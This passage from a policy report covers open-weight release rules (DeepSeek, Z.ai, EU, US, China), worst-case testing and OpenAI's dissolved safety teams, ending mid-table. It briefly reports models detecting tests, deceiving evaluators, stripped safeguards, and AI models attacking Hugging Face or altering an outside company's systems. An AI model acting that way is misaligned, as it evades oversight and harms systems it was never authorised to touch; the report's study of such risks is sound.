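| L3 | At or above the frontier | Red-line analysis showing a sufficient margin between the remaining risk and the red line, an internal written record and committee approval |

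TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) explains that a model's overall ranking doesn't determine its level. A model could trail Kimi K3.1 Pro on most tests and still reach L2 or L3 if it was unusually good at writing exploits. This is sensible because an attacker needs only one dangerous ability.

Approval to offer a model through DeepSeek's website or API doesn't authorise releasing its weights for download, according to Exame (2026). Inc. Russia reports that if DeepSeek can't show a sufficient margin at L3, it can delay the release, substitute another version or limit particular abilities. DeepSeek may still sell hosted access. The company hasn't said it will withhold any specific model and says it remains committed to open weights.

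Separate approval lets DeepSeek keep its service-level controls on a model it considers too dangerous to publish. It also makes the company's motives harder to judge. Customers who can't download a model have to pay DeepSeek to run it, so withholding the weights could help its business as well as safety. Alibaba released the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6 only through its API. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks the most likely reason was commercial, since Alibaba sells cloud computing.

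### How DeepSeek judges its own margin

The line between L1 and L2 moves whenever someone publishes a stronger open model. If a rival releases one that is better at hacking, DeepSeek's next model may drop from L2 to L1 without being any safer. If every company followed such a rule, total risk could keep growing without any of them facing the stricter conditions.

The red lines could prevent this, because they needn't depend on what rivals have released. In the published descriptions, however, red-line analysis starts at L2. An L1 model might therefore not undergo that analysis, even if the strongest open model had already crossed a red line. The safety assessment for L1 models may cover some of the same issues.

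Assigning a level also takes judgement. DeepSeek's policy doesn't apply to Z.ai's GLM-5.3, but that model shows how evidence can conflict. In Z.ai's own tests, it was better at finding known software flaws than two leading American models, which would suggest L3 for cyberattacks. The US government estimated that GLM-5.3's cyber capability was about four months behind the leading American systems, which would suggest L2. In such a case, DeepSeek would have to decide which evidence to trust. It would probably also have to rely on published scores for some of the strongest closed models, since their developers restrict access to them.

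At L3, the decision depends on the margin. DeepSeek says its red lines rest mainly on expert judgement and on an emerging international discussion, according to *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*. Suppose the company set a red line at a 10% chance that an unskilled attacker could complete some dangerous task with the model's help. Its testers then estimate the chance at 6%, with an error of 5 percentage points either way. The apparent margin is 4 points, but the true figure could be above the line. One committee might call this sufficient and another might not. (These numbers are invented.)

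DeepSeek sets the risk limit, measures how far the model is from it and decides whether that margin is large enough. It keeps the record of that decision internal, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. A written record is still better than none, because it makes it harder for managers to claim later that nobody raised a concern, and a regulator could ask to see it.

The new AI Technology Ethics Committee must have at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. Members come from the management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and the committee may invite outside experts. A mixed committee should notice more problems than a product team alone. But every regular member works for the company, and some presumably have targets that depend on releasing models. The committee is too new for anyone to know whether it would refuse to approve a release.

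DeepSeek plans to review its AI risk management policy at least once a year, and sooner if regulations or risks change significantly, according to Bnews' *DeepSeek công bố chính sách quản lý rủi ro AI*.

These weaknesses also appear at other companies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) finds that the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear authority to make decisions. DeepSeek does name the body that must approve a release, but its red lines and auditing look no stronger than those of the American companies.

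### Green, yellow and red zones

In November 2026, Concordia AI and Z.ai published a framework by Tse and colleagues that sorts models by the risk that would remain after release instead of by their rank among competitors.

A model is in the green zone if the remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even after someone removes its refusals or fine-tunes it for harm. The developer can publish the weights with documentation and basic safety practices. In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only if the developer and the hosting platforms take further measures. The developer might release the model in stages, limit it to vetted researchers, or offer it through an API while deciding whether to publish the weights. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release. If the developer learns only after publication that a model belongs in the red zone, it has to rely on platforms, defenders and other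 outsiders to reduce the harm.

Reviewers choose a zone by considering where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what those people could get it to do, and how well society could cope. Tse and colleagues describe four kinds of user, ranging from ordinary people with off-the-shelf tools to organisations with resources comparable to the developer's. Publishing the weights gives all of them access at once, and the least skilled can use copies that the most skilled have altered. Reviewers therefore need to consider more than whether a typical user could make the model dangerous.

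The green zone is stricter than DeepSeek's L1. A model weaker than existing open ones would qualify for L1, but it would be green only if its altered versions were acceptably safe too. But DeepSeek's levels are easier to apply, because ranking models on a test is simpler than estimating the total harm that altered versions might cause.

The two documents also differ on loss of control, which DeepSeek includes among its four areas. Tse and colleagues leave it out because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse than a closed release would, but they would add it if such evidence appeared. Their position is reasonable as a claim about how likely a model is to misbehave. Testing for loss of control still seems justified, because a developer can shut down a closed model that starts acting dangerously, while nobody can shut down every copy of an open one.

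The documents share at least one idea. In a passage quoted by Exame, DeepSeek writes that the question is rarely whether to release a model, but through which channel and under what conditions. Tse and colleagues make almost the same point, and DeepSeek may have drawn on their framework, since it had also hired Concordia AI to test V4 Pro. Under this wording, some form of publication is the default, and a reviewer who believed a model shouldn't be released at all would have to argue against that default.

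### The staged release of GLM-5.3

Tse and colleagues use GLM-5.3 to illustrate a staged release. In August 2026, Z.ai cited the model's dual-use risks, let vetted security partners evaluate it first in controlled settings, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This process corresponds to the framework's yellow zone, although the framework appeared about three months later.

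Staging gives defenders time to use the model to find and repair flaws before attackers can download it. It also gives the developer several chances to stop the release. Their value depends on what would make the developer stop, and the framework's account doesn't name the partners, describe their findings or give a result that would have prevented publication.

After the release, Anthropic's researchers got past GLM-5.3's safeguards with simple techniques and made an altered copy that rarely refused. Z.ai's reviewers may have missed how easy this was, or they may have known and considered the risk tolerable because few people can run such a large model. Outsiders can't tell which without seeing the review. In July, a senior Z.ai engineer made a similar argument to Cheung and Wang (2026, *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*), saying that publishing the weights of the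 most advanced Chinese models changes little because most people lack the computing power to use them at a threatening scale. That argument wouldn't cover the smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash.

### How often developers publish test results

The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports the results of an October 2026 study in which the research firm SemiAnalysis tried to measure how much Chinese developers disclose. The study covered 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by nine companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai.

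| Safety disclosure | Releases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Published result for the specific model | 31 | 3.6% |
| Result available at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| No safety disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |

The nine releases in the second row are among the 31 in the first. A result counted only if it concerned a named model and gave a number or a substantive finding on a topic such as harmful answers, jailbreaks, privacy or dangerous capabilities. A company's statement that it had trained a model to be safe didn't count.

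The 3.6% figure almost certainly understates how much testing companies did. They may have tested models privately, as SemiAnalysis acknowledges. Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) adds that SemiAnalysis didn't extend a flagship model's results to its other sizes and versions. If a company tested its flagship and then released nine smaller versions without separate results, its rate would be 10%, even if the flagship was by far the most dangerous. The count also includes 116 research models and goes back to 2021, when models were much weaker. SemiAnalysis warns against ranking the companies by these percentages because they name and count versions differently.

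The study also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks together. This finding concerns the strongest models and the most serious dangers, so the number of minor versions doesn't affect it. The study gave no comparable figures for American companies, although several of them publish safety reports with major models. It covered both closed and open models, so it can't show that companies disclose less when they publish weights.

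Outside organizations test some Chinese models. CAICT, a Chinese government research institute, has run an AI safety benchmark since April 2024 and works with an industry alliance to get companies to take part, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026). Concordia AI has published an assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro. Both efforts depend at least partly on companies agreeing to participate.

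American developers of open models can be opaque too. *Beyond the Binary* notes that Meta released its most advanced open models in 2025 without publishing an assessment against its own safety framework. Outsiders cannot verify that a company followed its framework or that the framework worked. They can repeat some of the tests on the published weights, but they won't learn what the reviewers knew at release or whether anyone objected.

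### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act is binding, and it applies to models offered in the EU even if the developer is based elsewhere. It exempts openly licensed general-purpose models from some duties, chiefly preparing technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the models. Developers of these models must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content.

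The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the European Commission can also designate models below that level. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce its risks and report incidents, whether or not it publishes the weights. This limit is sensible because small developers avoid most of the paperwork, but a company that has trained a very powerful model can't avoid testing it by publishing the weights.

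A computing threshold is easy to check but measures danger only indirectly. A developer that trains efficiently, or fine-tunes heavily for one risky skill, could stay below the threshold and still produce a model that is more dangerous in that area than a larger one. The Commission would then have to notice and designate the model, perhaps after people had downloaded it.

The Code of Practice helps companies show that they comply. Signing is voluntary, but signatories commit to writing a safety framework that explains how they will manage systemic risks. *Beyond the Binary* explains that the code emphasises pre-release safeguards, clear documentation and warnings to downstream users because developers have trouble monitoring open models after release.

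Even under the Act, the developer performs the assessment and doesn't need a permit to publish. The Commission can fine a provider, evaluate a model itself, and require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Under the Act's timetable, these powers over general-purpose models began in August 2026. They could deter a careless release, but an order to recall a published model wouldn't retrieve the copies people already have.

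### What the United States reviews

The Trump administration introduced a voluntary review of advanced models in August 2026. According to The Next Web, it checks certain closed frontier models for cyber risk and reportedly excludes open ones. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, says little is publicly known about the programme, but he understands that it excludes both American open models and the Chinese ones that many American companies use.

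MacCarthy attributes the exclusion partly to a lobbying campaign by Nvidia and others against restrictions on Chinese open models. He agrees that a ban would have been a terrible idea but thinks the campaign went too far when it also kept open models out of safety reviews. His example is Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1, which altered an outside company's systems during a cybersecurity test. Meta then planned to publish the weights of the next version, which the exclusion would have exempted from government review. The exclusion has its priorities backwards, because a developer can no longer correct a model once its weights are published.

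Participation is voluntary, although MacCarthy considers it "voluntary in name only" because the government could threaten uncooperative companies with export controls. The temporary suspension of Claude Fable 5 suggests that such threats are credible for closed models, but Cheung and Wang report that the US government has no legal tool for controlling published weights. A rule issued in January 2025 would have required export licences for the weights of advanced closed models but not for published weights, and the government rescinded it two days before it was due to take effect.

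CAISI, the US government's testing center, examines Chinese open models after their release. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI (2026) completed its assessment 22 days later, on 8 July. The findings could help companies decide whether to use the model and help defenders know what to expect, but they came too late to affect Z.ai's decision to publish it.

### What China requires

China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, published on 14 September 2026, warns that models might acquire permissions or resources without authorisation, deceive evaluators and hide what they can do. The national cybersecurity standards committee wrote it under the supervision of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. According to SemiAnalysis, the framework imposes no mandatory duties linked to a model's capability. Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that the previous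 version wasn't binding either, but thought it might indicate what future standards and regulations would contain.

China has binding rules on AI, but they deal mainly with applications and their effects on users. The 2023 measures on generative AI services apply to both open and closed models and focus on issues such as content control, intellectual property and users' rights. Companies must also label AI-generated content and report incidents. None of these rules requires a developer to check, before publishing a model's weights, whether the model could help someone build a weapon.

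The government has more power than these rules suggest. Webster is certain that Beijing could stop a Chinese company from releasing weights, by legal or other means, and concludes that officials didn't see DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. He thinks they might change their minds if a Chinese model caused a cyber catastrophe, or if someone showed that a model could help create a dangerous pathogen. They may also expect American developers to run into new dangers first, which would give China time to react, though perhaps not much, since open models are only months behind.

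Some Chinese scholars want a clearer procedure. Cheung and Wang describe a three-tier proposal by Chen Bing of Nankai University. Developers would register ordinary open models with the government, submit frontier ones to a security assessment and export controls, and in principle keep the most sensitive ones closed. Another scholar, Huang Li, would ban the publication of any weights that could be used to work out how to make biological or chemical weapons or to find system vulnerabilities. Taken literally, Huang's rule might forbid publishing the weights of most good coding models, since they can find vulnerabilities.

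These ideas hadn't become law by August 2026, but the Ministry of Commerce had already met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on the most advanced models. A company might well hold back a model after such a meeting, and outsiders might never learn why.

| Rule or review | Binding? | Effect before an open release |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | The developer must test the model and reduce risks if it has systemic risk |
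| EU Code of Practice | No, but signatories can use it to show compliance | The developer writes and follows a safety framework |
| US federal review | No | Apparently none, because it excludes open models |
| China's Framework 3.0 | No | Guidance on risks and safeguards |
| China's generative AI rules | Yes | Mostly duties about content and users, with no test for dangerous capabilities |

### Is it pointless to test a model whose safeguards anyone can remove?

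A common argument against reviewing open models is that the review examines the wrong model. The developer tests a version with its refusals in place, and an attacker uses one without them. MacCarthy cites Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI, who asked an altered Chinese model how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic. The model answered. (An answer doesn't show that the instructions would work.)

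The argument is right about tests that only count refusals. Two models could each refuse 97% of dangerous requests, but with their refusals removed, one might complete 10% of the steps in a dangerous project and the other 80%. A refusal test would rate them equally safe. CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 might resist jailbreaks better than other Chinese open models has a similar limitation. It is useful to a company building a chatbot, but it doesn't show how dangerous an altered copy would be.

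MacCarthy replies that people can also remove safeguards from closed models, through fine-tuning or distillation, and that this is no reason to leave safeguards out. This is true, but it doesn't explain what anyone would learn from testing an open model. Worst-case testing, which OpenAI used before it published gpt-oss, is a better answer. In the imaginary example, it would let the developer find out which of the two models was dangerous while it could still withhold the weights.

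According to Tse and colleagues, ordinary tests give only a lower bound on what a model could do in the worst case, because someone who alters it may get more out of it. Simulated attacks on the weights give a better estimate of the most it could do. The researchers recommend trying a wide range of changes, including fine-tuning, direct edits to the weights, pruning, and merging the model with another.

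The estimate can still be too low. Testers have limited time, while attackers can keep working on a published model for years and will have better tools later. Some advanced models can also detect tests and may behave differently during them. Worst-case testing is therefore better at showing that a model is dangerous than that it is safe. Even if the altered model fails the dangerous task, a more skilled team might get it to succeed, which is a reason to leave a wide margin.

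DeepSeek's policy may fall short here. According to TechNode and Exame, the company turns off its service-level protections when it tests models it is considering releasing for download. That removes the filters on its servers, but not necessarily the refusals trained into the model. Unless its testers also train those refusals away, they will be measuring what an ordinary user could do with the download, and the model could look safe because it refuses harmful requests, as it could in a refusal test.

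Critics also doubt that anyone could act on a bad result. MacCarthy quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng, who argues that weights spread around the world within minutes of publication, so an American ban would stop only legitimate users. MacCarthy answers that governments can reach the platforms and cloud companies that most users depend on. He accepts that foreign facilities would remain a problem and wants international cooperation, especially with China.

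Peng's objection is strong against a ban imposed after publication, but it doesn't apply to testing before release, when only the developer and perhaps a few partners have the weights. The developer can still delay the model, offer it only through a server, or try to remove the dangerous ability. Alibaba and Tencent have both released advanced models with reduced offensive cyber capabilities. Worst-case testing could show whether an attacker can restore those capabilities through further training.

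## Which safety teams have been dissolved, and where did their work go?

OpenAI has ended three safety-related teams since 2024: Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment. It moved their remaining members elsewhere in the company. OpenAI denies a report that it also disbanded a fourth team, Preparedness. Microsoft ended its ethics and society team in 2023 and cut the jobs.

| Team and dates | Size and task | Company's account | Where staff and duties went | Still disputed or unclear |
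|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics and society, Microsoft (to March 2023) | About seven people at the end; applied the company's AI principles to product design | Part of wider job cuts; other responsible-AI staff stayed | Staff laid off; a separate office kept setting AI rules | Who took over the design work |
| Superalignment, OpenAI (July 2023 to May 2024) | About 25 people at the end; research on controlling AI smarter than humans | Researchers would work better inside the wider research arm | Other OpenAI research teams | Whether OpenAI kept its computing pledge, and whom the pledge covered |
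| AGI Readiness, OpenAI (to October 2024) | Size unclear; advice on preparing for much more capable AI | The change accompanied its leader's resignation | Other OpenAI departments | Which duties continued |
| Mission Alignment, OpenAI (September 2024 to early 2026) | Seven people; promoting the company's mission | Routine reorganisation | Other OpenAI teams; its leader became chief futurist, then left | Little, apart from how to describe its task |
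| Preparedness, OpenAI (from late 2023) | Size unclear; assessing catastrophic risks from models | OpenAI says it did not disband the team | Separate leaders for separate risks, all under the head of safety | Whether it still exists as a team |

News outlets differ on how many safety teams OpenAI has dissolved. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) counts three: Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Preparedness. Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli* adds Mission Alignment, which makes four, but still calls Preparedness the third.

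### Superalignment

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced the Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) explains the problem the team was meant to solve. The company trained its models partly on human judgements of their answers, but people won't be able to reliably judge what a system much smarter than them is doing.

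The team planned to build an AI system roughly as good as a human alignment researcher, then use large amounts of computing power to have it do the research. The team would first have to make sure it could trust that system. It intended to use AI to help people evaluate work they couldn't check alone, to search automatically for bad behavior and for warning signs inside the model, and to deliberately train some misaligned models to see whether its tests caught them. OpenAI wanted to solve the core technical problems within four years.

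The announcement described this as an addition to the company's existing work on the safety of ChatGPT and on misuse, bias and disinformation. Other staff did that existing work before, during and after the team's existence.

The team lasted just over ten months. In November 2023 Sutskever, then a board member, voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and publicly regretted it when the staff revolted. Altman returned and Sutskever left the board. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites people familiar with the team who said Sutskever played no part in directing it after that. OpenAI announced his departure in mid-May 2024, and Leike resigned the same week. The company then told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them.

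Holmes writes in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that OpenAI said it had folded the researchers into its broader research arm instead of keeping them in a separate group. By then the team had published at least one substantial result, a December 2023 paper on getting a weaker AI model to control a stronger one.

### The computing pledge

Alongside the new team, OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute means computing power, mostly time on specialised chips. About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never got close to that amount. They said its quarterly budget was far smaller, and that managers routinely rejected its requests for extra chips between budgets. Bob McGrew, vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and others, including chief technology officer Mira Murati, took part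 in the decisions. OpenAI, McGrew and Murati didn't respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

In a separate report relayed by OODA Loop, a person from the team similarly said that OpenAI often denied requests for even a fraction of the promised computing power. The New Yorker reported in 2026 that the team got about 1% to 2%, on the company's oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew's summary.

Whether OpenAI broke the promise depends partly on its terms. The 20% applied to computing power secured by July 2023, so it became a smaller share of the company's total as OpenAI acquired more chips. The schedule was vague. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether to expect 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little at first and most of it in the last year.

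Call the computing power secured by July 2023 C. On an even schedule, OpenAI owed 0.05C a year:

0.20C ÷ 4 = 0.05C

An even schedule would have given the team about 0.043C by mid-May 2024. If The New Yorker's figure is also a share of C, the team got less than half of that. If OpenAI planned to provide only 1% in the first year and most of the rest in the fourth, the same figure would have been enough. OpenAI could in theory have met the literal pledge as late as July 2027, but not through this team, which it closed in 2024.

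OpenAI later denied that it had promised the computing power to one team. In the summer of 2024, five senators sent the company a letter, published by the US Senate, asking whether it would honor the pledge and, if not, what share it was devoting to safety research. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied that the company would keep its promise over several years, BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported. His letter added that the commitment had always covered safety work across the company. The next day, Altman posted that at least 20% would go to safety efforts "across the entire company", as quoted by NDTV.

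Each side can cite the original announcement. In the opening paragraph, OpenAI introduces the new team and dedicates the 20% "to this effort". Further down, it dedicates the computing power to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment", calls the team its "chief basic research bet" and says it expects many teams to contribute. So OpenAI can fairly say that the pledge was never for Superalignment alone. The text offers less support for counting every kind of safety work towards the 20%, since it treats the safety of current products as separate.

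The sources also disagree on a smaller point, the timing of the chip shortage. Five of Kahn's sources said access to chips got worse after the attempt to remove Altman, when the team had lost the one member with enough influence to argue for its share. Another source said the shortage had existed from the beginning.

### What Leike and other departing researchers said

Leike's first public statement, on 15 May 2024, was "I resigned", according to Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*. Two days later he explained that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities, until they reached a breaking point. He wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and that his team had sometimes struggled to get the computing power it needed for crucial research. According to Goldman (2024), he ended by asking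 his former colleagues to act with the seriousness their work deserved and to change the company's culture.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike and agreed that safety work had to improve with each new model. They described a different approach, with rigorous testing of models under development and a tight feedback loop. Kahn understood this as a shift away from theoretical work on controlling more powerful future models.

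Daniel Kokotajlo, who had quit in April, told Vox that he had gradually lost trust in the leadership's ability to handle AGI responsibly. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is OpenAI's term for the system it is trying to build, which would be about as capable as a person across most tasks. By late August, Fortune (2024) had named eight more people who had left, including John Schulman, another cofounder, who went to Anthropic. Most of the eight had worked on safety research, but the list doesn't establish why each of them left.

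People leaving OpenAI at that time also had a financial reason to say nothing. They could lose shares they had already earned if they criticised the company, or even acknowledged that their exit agreements barred them from doing so. After Vox reported this, Altman said he hadn't known about the provision, was embarrassed by it and had never enforced it. Kwon later promised in his letter to the senators that OpenAI wouldn't enforce such agreements unless both sides had agreed not to criticise each other.

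### AGI Readiness

The AGI Readiness team advised on whether OpenAI and the rest of the world could cope with much more capable AI. Its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned in October 2024 after more than six years at the company. OpenAI disbanded the team and other departments absorbed it, according to the newsletter Obsolete.

Brundage wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI. He left partly because the company limited what he could publish. Unlike Altman, he had argued for cooperating with China on AI safety, because he thought a contest with a single winner would tempt companies to cut corners.

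### Mission Alignment

Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that OpenAI created Mission Alignment in September 2024 to promote the company's stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. Of the kinds of safety team described earlier, it was closest to a group of mission advisers. It wasn't an alignment research team, despite its name and some press descriptions.

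By February 2026 OpenAI had disbanded the team and moved its seven employees to other teams. OpenAI told TechCrunch this was a routine reorganisation. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became chief futurist and had left OpenAI by August.

### Preparedness before the dispute

The Preparedness team was much closer to OpenAI's release decisions. It assessed whether a model could cause catastrophic harm and worked on ways to reduce the danger. OpenAI formed the team in late 2023, when it also introduced its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company tracks such risks.

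The team's leadership changed often. Aleksander Mądry, an MIT professor, ran it until July 2024, when OpenAI moved him to work on AI reasoning. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela replaced him and gave up the role in the spring of 2025. He announced that he had become an "intern" on a team applying AI to healthcare, to return to hands-on work after years in management. OpenAI didn't publicly announce either change when it happened.

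An OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete in April 2025 that several teams now shared the preparedness work, divided among capabilities, evaluations and safety mitigations. The Safety Advisory Group had taken over decisions about which mitigations a model needed. Sandhini Agarwal led this staff committee, whose leadership rotates each year. OpenAI had therefore spread out much of the preparedness work by the spring of 2025, though it later denied having broken it up. A former employee told Obsolete that even insiders had trouble finding out what the company had promised on safety and who was doing it.

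The Safety and Security Committee sits above the staff committee. OpenAI set it up in May 2024 to advise the full board on critical safety decisions. Its original members included Altman, Mądry and Schulman. Altman left that September, when Zico Kolter, a board member and Carnegie Mellon professor, became its chair.

Dylan Scandinaro joined from Anthropic in February 2026 to lead Preparedness. It's unclear how far his appointment brought the scattered work back together.

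### Safety and research under one executive

On 10 July 2026 Wired reported that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving OpenAI after a reorganisation. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems while the company looked for a permanent replacement (Stan, 2026).

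Heidecke had joined in 2021 as a safety analyst and had run safety systems since 2024, when Lilian Weng left. His responsibilities included model alignment and the preparedness evaluations. The reorganisation changed whom the safety teams reported to but didn't close any of them. It was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed them under a research leader.

### Did OpenAI disband Preparedness?

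In mid-August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. According to the newspaper, senior staff in existing teams had taken over areas such as biological and cyber risk. The report drew particular attention because OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face weeks earlier.

OpenAI told several outlets, including ETV Bharat (*OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026), "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." It said its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain, whom it called its head of safety.

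Both accounts describe the work as divided by subject. Scandinaro no longer leads Preparedness, but he remains at OpenAI and studies the implications of AI systems that improve themselves. The Next Web notes that nobody appears to have lost a job.

Accounts differ on whether the people doing this work are still a team, and on how much changed in July. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) corrects an earlier version that repeated the Financial Times report. Engadget now says it understands that the only change was Scandinaro's departure from the top job, and apologises for the earlier version. The Next Web kept its original article and added a note above it with OpenAI's denial. In the note, The Next Web admits that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing, and adds that the Financial Times hasn't withdrawn its report.

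The disagreement may come partly from the earlier history. If several teams had shared the work since 2025, insiders could disagree about whether removing the head of Preparedness ended the team or only changed its manager. The team's size before and after July, and whether the subject leaders share any staff, would be better evidence of what happened than the word "disbanded", but the published statements don't include this information.

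OpenAI's reason for the change is also uncertain. Engadget originally reported that OpenAI had called it part of a "streamlining process" ahead of its stock market listing, at a time when Altman wanted staff to drop "side quests" and concentrate on ChatGPT. OpenAI didn't mention streamlining in its denial.

### Three dismissals and a resignation at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety and alignment. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. They say the company used a pretext to punish them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

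Their accounts center on METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risk of people losing control of AI. OpenAI had brought METR in to examine the attack. Korbak said the company objected to how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni said he was told in his exit call that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking, and denies sharing any of the company's intellectual property. He also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its relationship with METR.

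OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) notes that the company wasn't more specific. Without the details, outsiders can't check either side's account.

The researchers also wrote to OpenAI's safety leadership, asking it to keep working with outside evaluators, preserve people's ability to monitor what models do, and protect open discussion between its own safety researchers and those elsewhere. They warned that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI replied that it agreed with the recommendations and remained committed to bringing in evaluators.

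David Robinson, who led OpenAI's work on safety transparency, left that autumn after more than three years and published his reasons in The Atlantic. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* summarises the essay. Robinson thinks OpenAI fixes problems only after they appear, which makes failures certain, and that AI companies should learn from nuclear engineering and aviation. He considered staying to argue for this but decided the company moved too fast for anyone to change its thinking from inside.

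### Microsoft, Google and xAI

Microsoft's ethics and society team worked with product designers to turn the company's general AI principles into decisions about particular features. It had about 30 members in 2020. A reorganisation in October 2022 moved most of them to other teams, leaving about seven. Microsoft laid off the rest in March 2023, during a round of 10,000 job cuts across the company. It kept its Office of Responsible AI, which sets rules for the whole business, and said it was still investing in this work. Former team members argued that the rules wouldn't affect products without people to apply them.

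Google similarly split up its Responsible Innovation team in early 2024, after the team's leader left. The team had reviewed new products against the company's AI principles, and Wired reported that this work passed to Google's trust and safety staff.

The record on xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is more about individuals than teams. Jimmy Ba, a cofounder who led AI safety, announced his departure on 10 February 2026, soon after xAI merged with Musk's SpaceX. Ba said he would remain close to the team, and Observer's *Elon Musk Loses Half of xAI's Founding Team* (2026) describes his exit as apparently amicable. It also reports that Dan Hendrycks, who runs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, stayed on as a safety adviser. Musk attributed some of the departures around that time to a restructuring meant to speed up the company's work.

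Two former employees, speaking anonymously, gave The Verge a harsher account, which The Decoder relays in *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. One said many colleagues had become disillusioned with the lack of safety standards for Grok, the company's chatbot, and with its focus on sexual content. The other said there was "zero safety whatsoever" at xAI and that Musk regarded safety measures as censorship.

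In June 2026 a former xAI engineer publicly claimed that the company had fired him for raising concerns about Grok's safety and about wider AI risks (Mullick, 2026, *Former xAI engineer alleges he was fired after raising Grok safety concerns*). Like the accounts given to The Verge, this is a former employee's allegation, and it doesn't establish that xAI closed a safety team.

### Additions to safety work

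Companies have also added people and outside scrutiny. In August 2026 Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. This work can protect customers' data and make model weights harder to steal, but it isn't alignment research or testing for dangerous capabilities. The figure therefore isn't directly comparable with the 25 people OpenAI reassigned from Superalignment.

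On 12 September Altman said that OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access to its models and practices. Meta recruited the team behind Virtue AI, a security startup, in June and parted with them about four months later, according to People Matters' *Meta hired an AI safety team*.

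## What can an outsider infer from the end of a safety team?

When a company closes a safety team, outsiders have some reason to think safety has become a lower priority there. This evidence is usually weak on its own, because companies also close teams when a leader leaves, a project ends, or managers reorganise the whole company. Outsiders can learn much more from what happens to the team's work, powers and resources afterwards.

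### Costly signals and cheap talk

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, asked how employers can learn about applicants before hiring them. Applicants can claim to be productive, but unproductive ones will say the same because it takes no money or effort. Game theorists call such statements cheap talk. A degree can be more convincing, even if it taught the applicant nothing useful, as long as unproductive people find it harder to get.

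In Spence's example, some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others are worth 2. Each unit of education costs the less productive workers 1, counting money, time and effort, and costs the more productive workers half as much. Employers pay 2 to anyone with at least y* units of education and 1 to everyone else. Getting the education therefore raises a worker's pay by 1. Less productive workers won't bother if y* is more than 1, and more productive workers will if y*/2 is less than 1. So when

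1 < y* < 2

only the productive workers get the education, and employers are right to rely on it. If education cost everyone the same, both groups would make the same choice and employers would learn nothing from it.

By the same logic, a safety team is a convincing signal only if it costs more to a company that doesn't care about safety. Salaries don't pass this test, since every company pays them. The power to stop a release does. A company that would fix a dangerous model anyway gives up little by granting that power, while a company determined to launch on schedule gives up a lot. Suppose a reputation for safety is worth 10 to either company. (The numbers are invented.)

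| Type of team | Cost to a careful company | Cost to a careless company | Who creates one |
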